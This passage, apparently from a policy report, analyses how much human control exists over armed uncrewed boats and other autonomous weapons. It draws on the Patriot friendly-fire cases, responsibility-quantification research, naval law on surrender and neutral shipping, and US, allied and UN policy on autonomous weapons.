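The Patriot battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the crew. The aircraft did not answer a friend-or-foe signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, roughly what the 60-knot boat allows, and they fired within their rules. The board of inquiry noted that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

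The crew also had little independent evidence to challenge the label. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had probably lost power without warning the airmen. The battery was operating without one set of friend-or-foe codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

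The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the 30-day campaign. Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three aircrew. The board found that the batteries operated largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But the campaign involved only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, amid some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had misclassified 1 flight in 1,000 as a missile (a hypothetical rate), it would have raised about 41 false alarms alongside nine correct ones.

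The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war were friendly fire, which fits two incidents out of eleven. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, and said this would require changes to software, displays and training. The training mattered because, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a briefing that control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years. It said some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Telling these officers to question the software more often would have done little, because they were out of practice at judging the alternatives.

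Automation also had successes in the same campaign. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

### Measuring what the operator contributes

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's advice too readily. The Patriot crew's decision fits that description, while the *Vincennes* crew trusted one another over correct data. Someone in each crew could have stopped the shot, so having an override is a poor measure of how much a person controls the outcome.

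Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a better one. They imagine a weapon that meets two kinds of object, targets and harmless things that resemble targets. Software labels each object. An operator sees the label, has some separate evidence and decides whether to engage, so the operator always has the last word. The human share of the decision is

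share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome (engage or not), Y is the software's label, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the label is known, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The share that remains, H(Z | Y) / H(Z), is 0 if the outcome always follows the label and 1 if the label gives no clue to the outcome.

In an invented example, the software labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator accepts 95% of both target and non-target labels. The outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.29 bits remain once the label is known, so the operator's share is 29%. If the operator accepts 99% of labels, that share is only 8%.

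The model then calculates how often a perfectly rational operator should go along with the software. This depends mainly on sensitivity, meaning how well the operator and the software can each tell targets from harmless objects. When the software is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the human share falls below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero. The operator's formal power to refuse doesn't change, but a rational operator with much worse information has little reason to use it.

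If the operator and the software are equally good, the operator's share is 40 to 60% when both are accurate and 60 to 80% when both are poor. This share can also rise when the two weigh errors differently. In one comparison, the software was three times as sensitive as the operator, and the operator's share was under 10% when both set similar thresholds. It rose to 40 to 50% when their thresholds differed more than tenfold, because the operator then had reason to distrust recommendations based on someone else's priorities.

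The share measures the operator's influence, not their usefulness. An operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%. One who corrected the software's single mistake in every 100 contacts, and otherwise agreed with it, would score about 8%, though that correction might save a ferry. A low share shows that the software determines most outcomes, which matters when someone has to answer for them, but it doesn't show that a navy could safely remove the operator.

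The model leaves out time, so it gives approval control and veto control the same score. Adding the time budget distinguishes them. If the operator never answers in time, the outcome under veto control always follows the software's label and the human share is zero, whereas under approval control no shot is fired.

### People with a better machine beside them

The model describes a perfectly rational operator, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how real people behave. In one experiment, 60 students played factory inspectors. They saw a rectangle for up to 30 seconds and decided whether it was an intact item or a defective one, which tended to be longer. The lengths of intact and defective items overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A red or green light showed a computer's classification.

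The two batches were easy to tell apart for half the students (a sensitivity of 2.3) and hard for the other half (1.0). Every student worked with a good aid, which was right 87% of the time, and a poor one, which was right 69% of the time. They did 100 trials with each, the first 50 mainly as practice. A correct answer earned one point, rejecting an intact item lost one, and accepting a defective item lost two.

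| Student's task | Aid | Best human share | Actual human share | Best joint sensitivity | Actual joint sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The students with the hard task and the good aid should have relied almost entirely on the aid. Instead, they gave their own judgment 46% of the weight, and their joint sensitivity with the aid was 2.0, below the 2.3 that the aid achieved alone. Students who had the good aid and could also see the difference well did best, but they too fell short of what was possible.

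This is the reverse of automation bias, so the experiment is evidence that people do not always defer to machines. It is weaker evidence about a naval operator. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, which an operator watching distant boats seldom does, and they had 30 seconds with a single rectangle and nothing else to attend to. They also knew they were comparing two aids, which may have encouraged them to test the lights against their own judgment. Patriot crews had training and a threat to their lives that pushed them toward deferring to the machine.

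An operator can improve the decision by adding independent evidence, but may make it worse if they see only a blurrier version of the software's picture. A second camera angle, a radio call to the approaching boat or a harbour schedule could therefore help an operator more than a larger approval button.

### Choosing when a person should take over

If people perform better at some moments and software at others, a designer might switch control between them. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents a model of when a switch is worthwhile. The model includes a penalty for switching and the probability *p* that a person who should take over does so.

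If human control would reduce the expected cost by *D*, and trying to take over costs the human *h*, an attempt pays only when *p* × *D* is at least *h*. With *h* at 0.3, an attentive person with a 70% chance of acting should try when the benefit is above about 0.43. If the chance drops to 30%, the benefit has to reach 1.0. For the simplest case, they also derive the lowest *p* at which the human should seize control without waiting for the machine to offer it:

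*p* = *h* / (*h* + *a*)

where *a* is the machine's cost of handing over. In their test *a* was 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.6.

The test simulated a small drone descending to a set height in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

| Rule for control | Total cost | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated switching | 40.5 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 100% |
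| Always autonomous | 45.6 | 0% |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 41% |

The most obvious rule, switching to the human whenever the error grew large, performed worst. It did not factor in the penalty for switching or the chance that the human would respond. A USV that passes only the hardest contacts to its operator at the last moment follows much the same rule, and the operator would receive them after most of the available time had passed.

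The numbers themselves don't apply to weapons. The "human" was a control formula that corrected errors more forcefully than the machine's formula did, and the descent lasted three seconds, too short for a real person to take over and achieve much. The penalty scores also measured flying performance, where an error can be corrected a moment later.

Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating *p* from how often people intervene, and alerting them if it falls too low. On an armed boat that would be misleading, because an operator who rarely cancels a shot may be inattentive, or the software may rarely be wrong, and a navy cannot tell which from the intervention rate alone. It could instead insert harmless test contacts that the operator should veto, and count how many the operator catches in the time available.

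### Is an override worth having?

Critics of human oversight argue that an override becomes a formality once machines outpace people. Douer and Meyer warn that future systems may include humans "to simply fulfill regulatory requirements" without any real effect on performance. The person may then take the blame for an outcome they hardly influenced. The US delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons similarly said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little, if any, judgment (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

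The budget supports this criticism only in some conditions. With one 60-knot boat identified at 3.1 km, the operator has 54 seconds for a 25-second judgment, and can intervene if there is adequate information to judge by. With three boats, or with identification at 1.5 km, the operator does not have time to judge at least one contact. A navy that claims to keep a person in control should therefore be able to state the number of contacts, the closing speed and the visibility at which the claim stops being true.

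Supporters of autonomy argue that the machine should decide because human intervention is so slow. Their strongest example is missile defence. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second, the sensors identify it at 10 km and the defender must fire before it is within 2 km, the available time is about 27 seconds. Sensor and link delays leave 13 seconds for judgment, half of what the operator needs. Patriot's record against ballistic missiles also shows that largely automatic operation can work when the threat is distinctive.

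The argument for removing the operator is weaker for small boats. It saves the 25 seconds of judgment and the 4 seconds of link delay, but the sensors still take 10 seconds and their picture is no clearer. Against a 60-knot boat identified at 1.5 km, software would have about 6 seconds to decide, compared with 2 for a person. That may be enough time to fire, but not to find out whether the driver is lost. In the Tornado case, a slower reaction would probably have saved the aircraft. If poor visibility or an overloaded operator causes the shortage of time, a forward camera or a second operator addresses the cause more directly.

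Others would have people exercise judgment before the encounter, when they choose the area, the kinds of target and the duration of the mission. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds growing agreement that judgment before deployment can count, but says the parties may disagree on what this means in practice. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override, from indirect control, which rests on trust in how the system will perform. The US delegation favored indirect control when it said that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation".

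*The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this reasoning to blame. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon chooses to do so and can foresee that it might make mistakes, so the commander can be morally responsible if it kills the wrong person. That is a persuasive reason not to let commanders blame the machine. But foreseeing that some mistake may happen doesn't help anyone stop a particular one, so the argument settles who is responsible without making the people in the line of fire any safer.

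Earlier control solves the timing problem, because a commander can spend hours on a decision that an operator would have to make in 54 seconds. It works only while the commander's assumptions remain true. People chose Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles without time pressure, well before the Tornado appeared, but the criteria were too broad for the war the crews were fighting.

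The assumptions behind a commander's approval can go out of date quickly at sea, since a ferry at 25 knots covers 5 km in about six and a half minutes. The commander could renew the approval every few minutes after looking at an updated picture. But that requires a working link and someone with time to look, so the decision is again limited by the time available for a person to intervene.

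## The law and policy that govern autonomous fire at sea

The law of armed conflict sets no confidence threshold and no minimum time for an operator to decide. It places duties on the people who plan an attack or decide to carry it out, whichever weapon they use. Under the US military's Law of War Manual, a weapon need not make legal judgments, even if its software can establish facts, because the law binds the people who use it. If a vessel can fire without further approval, those people must meet their duties through the area, targets and settings they choose before it sails, and through any control they keep afterwards.

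### What an attacker at sea must do

The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 protects the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea. The most detailed treaty rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, but they mainly cover land warfare and attacks that affect civilians on land. When one ship fires at another, naval lawyers rely more on customary law and on the San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law that legal and naval experts completed in 1994. The manual isn't a treaty, and states may disagree with parts of it.

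An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, hold back if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the law protects the target.

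A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Waiting another minute to look at a boat is more feasible when the delay puts no crew at risk, either on the USV or on a ship it is guarding. In those cases, holding fire may be a legal duty as well as a sensible design choice.

The table gives a simplified version of the San Remo Manual's rules for different vessels.

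| Vessel | When an attack may be lawful | What confidence in the vessel's type leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy warship | At any time outside neutral waters, unless it has surrendered | Signs of surrender, and bystanders nearby |
| Enemy merchant ship | If it joins in the fighting, sails in convoy with enemy warships or resists capture, for example | What the ship is doing |
| Neutral merchant ship | If it acts for the enemy, or if there is good reason to suspect it of carrying contraband or running a blockade and it clearly refuses to stop after a warning | Its conduct, the warning and its response |
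| Hospital ship | Only if it commits harmful acts outside its humanitarian role and ignores a warning | Its conduct, the warning and its response |
| Small coastal fishing boat | Only if it stops being an innocent fishing boat, for example by helping the enemy's forces | What the boat is doing |

Recognising a vessel's type settles most of the legal question only if the vessel is an enemy warship. Even then, the USV may not attack in a neutral state's territorial waters, which can extend 12 nautical miles from the coast, so its area lock has to exclude them.

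Hospital ships are painted white with dark red crosses, which a thermal camera may not show. States must tell their opponents the names and dimensions of these ships at least ten days before using them, so a navy could load the list into a USV's software. The list would help the USV hold fire, but a ship would not become a target just because it was missing from the list.

Lawyers also disagree about whether an uncrewed vessel may attack at all. By tradition, only warships may carry out attacks and captures at sea, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Some conclude that a USV can't qualify. Others reply that the officer and crew can be ashore, or that the USV is a weapon of the ship that controls it. Navies are buying armed USVs, so practice will probably favour the second group. But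 that group's argument depends on an officer being in command, which is harder to maintain if the vessel has been out of contact for days.

### A merchant ship in the patrolled box

In a hypothetical case, an armed USV patrols a square of sea 10 km across. A neutral-flagged bulk carrier enters at 12 knots with its AIS transmitter on. Entering the square does not by itself make the carrier a target. Under the San Remo Manual, establishing a zone does not relieve a navy of its duties, and the same law applies inside the zone as outside. The zone must be no larger and last no longer than military necessity requires. The navy must announce it publicly, since a zone marked only on an operator's map gives ships no warning, and must allow safe passage where necessary.

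States have sometimes applied harsher rules. In the 1982 Falklands War, Britain declared a zone 200 nautical miles in radius and announced that it would treat any ship there without permission as hostile. Defenders of such zones argue that the announcement is itself a precaution because it keeps harmless ships away. The argument has merit, since by Bayes' rule a sensor flag is more likely to be correct when fewer harmless ships are present. In the earlier example, with 1 hostile vessel among 99 harmless ones, one flag gave a 32% probability that a vessel was hostile. If an announcement kept away nine in ten of the harmless vessels and none of the hostile ones, that probability would rise to about 83%.

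That is much stronger evidence, but nearly one flagged vessel in five would still be harmless. The ships that enter anyway probably also include some that never received the announcement, such as a fishing boat with its radio off.

The carrier would take about 27 minutes to cross the square, which is enough time to hail it, compare its AIS details with the radar track and get a person to look at the picture. The argument that humans are too slow therefore doesn't apply. If the navy suspects contraband, the usual next step is to board and search the ship, which an uncrewed vessel can't do. A general rule based on the Scientific Systems adviser's remark about hitting anything that enters a "geographic fence" would therefore be unlawful in waters where neutral ships may sail.

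Navies have long used sea mines, which explode without identifying the ship that sets them off. A 1907 Hague treaty regulates contact mines instead of banning them. Unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour after the minelayer loses control of them, and anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose. A USV that recognises ships could be a more discriminating weapon than a mine, but the comparison supports a short time limit and a public warning as much as automatic fire. A USV can also hail a ship and move aside, so the duty to take feasible precautions requires more of its users than of a minelayer.

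### A crew that tries to surrender

Suppose the guard boat's first burst disables the engine of an attacking motor boat 1 km away. If the people aboard then raise their hands and one waves a white shirt, the law forbids firing at them. Naval custom recognises several signs of surrender, including flying a white flag, lowering the national flag, taking to the lifeboats, or stopping the engines and answering the attacker's signals.

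When a boat stops to surrender, the software's confidence that it is the boat that attacked may rise, because a stationary target gives a steadier picture. With the camera from the worked example, a raised arm 10 cm wide covers only two pixels at 1 km. A system that fired on this confidence alone would fire again, with almost no evidence about whether the crew was surrendering.

The law is less clear on how far an attacker must go to make surrender possible. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States held that an offer of surrender counts only if the other side receives it and has a chance to act on it. That is reasonable for a missile already in flight, but applying it to a USV that cannot perceive surrender would let a navy avoid the rule on surrender through its choice of equipment. A better reading is that a navy should keep such a vessel away from crewed targets or have a person monitor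 what its sensors show.

A weapon system can allow for surrender without being able to recognise it. The gun could cease fire whenever the target stops, turns away or slows sharply, and stay locked until an operator has checked the target. An attacker might exploit this by stopping and then starting again. Killing or wounding people by pretending to surrender is a war crime, but some attackers would try it anyway. That risk is more acceptable for an uncrewed vessel than for a crewed one because no one is aboard.

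The law also protects shipwrecked people who take no further part in the fighting. After each engagement, the parties must take all possible measures to search for and collect survivors. A small USV can't do much of this alone, but it can report the position of people in the water and keep its camera on them. A half-sunk hull may still match the software's picture of the target, so the check before any second burst has to cover survivors as well as the hull.

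### How much doubt the law tolerates

Under Additional Protocol I, a person is presumed to be a civilian in cases of doubt, and an object with a normal civilian use, such as a house, is presumed to serve no military purpose. The San Remo Manual applies a similar presumption to vessels that are normally exempt from attack.

States interpret these rules differently. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it doesn't override the commander's duty to protect their troops. The United States never ratified the protocol, and for years its Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained such a presumption. A July 2023 revision instead directs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates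 that they are military objectives.

The difference matters little for an unknown motor boat, because a lack of information doesn't justify an attack under any of these readings. It could matter for the boat in the earlier example with a 96% probability of being hostile, because commanders might disagree about whether the remaining 4% amounts to substantial doubt.

Because of these presumptions, a confidence gate must require positive evidence that a contact is a lawful target and must never treat "unknown" as permission to fire. A gate that opened because the software had found no sign of civilian use would reverse the presumption.

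### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense also has a directive on autonomous weapons, which covers their design, testing, purchase and use. It excludes mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. A machine-gun bullet is unguided, but an automatic turret that selects targets is itself a weapon system, so the exclusion shouldn't exempt it.

Testing must show that the weapon works as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Trials of an armed USV should therefore include disguised boats, false AIS signals and jamming, as well as clear targets in calm weather. Changes to the software, such as a new ship-recognition model, require further testing to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features.

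Every weapon the directive covers must stay within set limits of time and area, or else stop or request operator input. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But only operator-supervised weapons must let a person stop an engagement in progress.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design and the planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Four kinds of use are exempt from this review.

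| Exempt use | Example at sea |
|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | A gun that fires only at boats an operator has selected |
| An operator-supervised weapon that defends staffed bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks | A guard boat that stops drone boats heading for a frigate |
| An operator-supervised weapon that defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels | A USV that shoots at drone boats attacking it |
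| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A device that jams a drone's radio |

The exemption from senior review is worded more broadly for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels than for those that defend crewed ships. A weapon that protects a crewed ship qualifies only if it provides local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", a condition that the exemption for uncrewed vessels omits. On a plain reading, a navy could field an automatic gun without senior review to protect an empty boat from slower and less urgent threats, but would need the review for a similar gun that protected a crew from the same threats. This may be a drafting error, but it reverses the usual priority of protecting people over equipment.

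Both defensive exemptions cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, not people. An uncrewed explosive boat clearly fits. It is unclear whether a motor boat with three people aboard does, because the boat is equipment but gunfire would probably kill the people in it. A cautious reading would exclude it, so the guard boat could fire automatically at uncrewed boats but would need senior review before it could fire automatically at crewed ones.

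An exempt weapon must still meet the rules on human judgment, testing and limits, and undergo a legal review. Officials must also document the reason for the exemption. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause covers only that review.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for keeping the waiver and leaving key terms ambiguous, though it welcomed some added design constraints and review requirements. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reported a more favourable view among advocates and experts, who thought the revision clarified the process without imposing major new limits on development. The two assessments are compatible because a flowchart can show an official which review applies without settling how much human judgment is enough.

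The directive would not allow a vessel to fire on a confidence score alone. But if a weapon had passed its tests and reviews and had a permitted area and time, the score could be the last condition for firing at a particular boat.

### Human judgment without approval of each shot

The directive requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, in a paper on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, that a person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". The directive therefore does not require a person to approve every attack, although many people think it does.

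The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The US government stated in a 2018 paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's primer, that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation, because the right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one weapon. This flexibility makes sense for a navy that needs different rules for incoming missiles and for fishing grounds, but it also makes the requirement hard to enforce, since two officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same USV without either clearly breaking the policy.

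US officials have described their practice in much firmer terms. In 2026, during the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." He added that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). A Pentagon official told CNN that under the 2023 directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, had said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

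These statements may accurately describe current operations, but the official's account of the directive doesn't match its text, which requires no human in the loop and sets out how the military can approve weapons that select and attack targets without one. Hegseth and Cooper were also speaking mainly about software that helps commanders find targets, which is a different use of AI from a gun that fires by itself. Their assurances are therefore weak evidence of how an armed USV would operate, and a later secretary could change the practice without breaking the directive.

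Gary Corn, a former senior military lawyer, told Lyngaas that after a mistaken strike, investigators would consider whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output behind it. For a USV, that would mean examining what the commander knew about the confidence figure, including whether anyone had tested it in similar weather and traffic.

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

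NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, set a 90-day deadline that passed on 3 September, and no revised directive has appeared in public. The White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the policy on military AI may stay secret.

The update must fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed.

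That definition could support a strict rule for armed USVs, since nobody can monitor or correct a vessel that has lost its link. It could also support a weak rule, because "corrective action" might mean changing the software after a mistaken attack. NSPM-11 itself sets no firing conditions, so it neither permits nor forbids firing on confidence alone.

One clause requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or prevent its use. A manufacturer therefore could not keep control of a remote lock on a boat's gun. The clause doesn't prevent the Navy from having such a lock, and the requirement for controllability is a reason to fit one.

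Senator Gallego's office (2026) released a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host US forces. Those countries might then restrict American access to bases or airspace. An adversary could exploit this by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

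The warning applies to armed USVs. With little effort, an opponent could make a local ferry look or move like an attacker, and a single wrongful shot at it could damage an alliance. That political harm, added to the loss of life, would raise F in the threshold formula and therefore the required confidence. But a higher threshold wouldn't be enough, because a good disguise can produce a high confidence score. Adversarial testing and a person with separate evidence would help more.

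Gallego also asked Hegseth six questions, including about protection against friendly fire, enemy manipulation and harm to civilians in host countries, and about whether the Pentagon briefs allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. The letter identifies plausible risks but cites no incident caused by a faster review, and it predates any new text. Its strongest point is about the timetable, because 90 days leaves little time to study how changes to the review process would affect weapons that take years to develop.

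### What Congress requires

Congress has so far overseen autonomous weapons mostly through reporting requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons for it. The secretary must also report to them annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 defence act added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers. Committee members may therefore learn of a revised directive, or of an armed USV that skipped senior review, before the public does.

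These duties apply to autonomous weapons in general, but Congress has also placed conditions on USVs as ships. The defence act for fiscal 2021 held back full development of the Navy's medium and large USVs until the service had qualified their engines and electrical systems, because nobody would be aboard to repair them. That condition is sensible for a ship that must cross an ocean, but it does not test whether the ship can distinguish a tanker from a warship.

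*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes stricter rules in a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 for the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The draft would write the senior review into law and require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, intervention and a fail-safe return to manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each target selection.

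The draft would go further than the directive, which allows some autonomous weapons to operate without live supervision. The draft covers how the military uses a weapon as well as how engineers design it, so a navy might struggle to justify sending an armed USV to attack new targets beyond radio contact. Much would still depend on how "supervision" is defined. An operator who can see a map but not the target provides some supervision, but not enough to notice a surrender.

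The draft also calls for a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be more useful than another definition of human judgment. If armed USVs logged each confidence score and investigators later established what the contact had been, testers could check the software's calibration in real use. However, the draft gives an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, and Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

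The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would also extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change". The extension could matter most for large missile carriers, which may receive their targets from elsewhere.

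Committee approval did not make either version law. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still calling for strong safeguards in the bill, so none of these proposals should count as a current limit on armed USVs.

### British and Australian policy

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the system live or by setting limits on it beforehand. The Royal Navy could therefore use a USV that fired without a person approving each shot, if the government judged that the preset limits provided enough human involvement. British policy is closer to the American position than the different wording suggests.

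Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard, according to a commentary on The Cove, an Australian Army professional development website. The commentary describes commanders who have 90 seconds to decide on AI targeting recommendations that they can't fully audit but must take responsibility for. It also stresses that an Australian commander answers to Australian law even when a partner's forces use another standard.

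The same issue would arise in a joint fleet if an American ship sent an Australian USV a target labelled only "hostile". An agreed threshold would help only if both navies measured confidence the same way.

### The Geneva talks

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the legal news site JURIST.

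They instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the compromise as a significant step after more than a decade of talks.

The United States favoured voluntary norms over an immediate treaty. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. It also wanted the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The Congressional Research Service puts support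 for a complete ban, a much stricter position, at about 30 countries.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots said the weaker mandate would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Russia is right that existing law applies, and the examples of the merchant ship and the surrendering crew show that it can rule out many attacks. Supporters of a treaty have the better argument on verification. The current rules require a commander to do everything feasible, but they don't require a navy to disclose how often its software is wrong or to keep a person in contact with an armed vessel. A protocol could add such duties.

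It could also repeat the ambiguity in national policies. If "meaningful human control" includes limits that people set before a mission, a USV could still fire at a new target once the target's score passed a threshold. If it requires a person to judge each attack, the vessel would need approval control and a working link. The experts have until the end of 2028 to choose between these meanings or find wording that covers both. Any binding protocol would apply only to states that accepted it.
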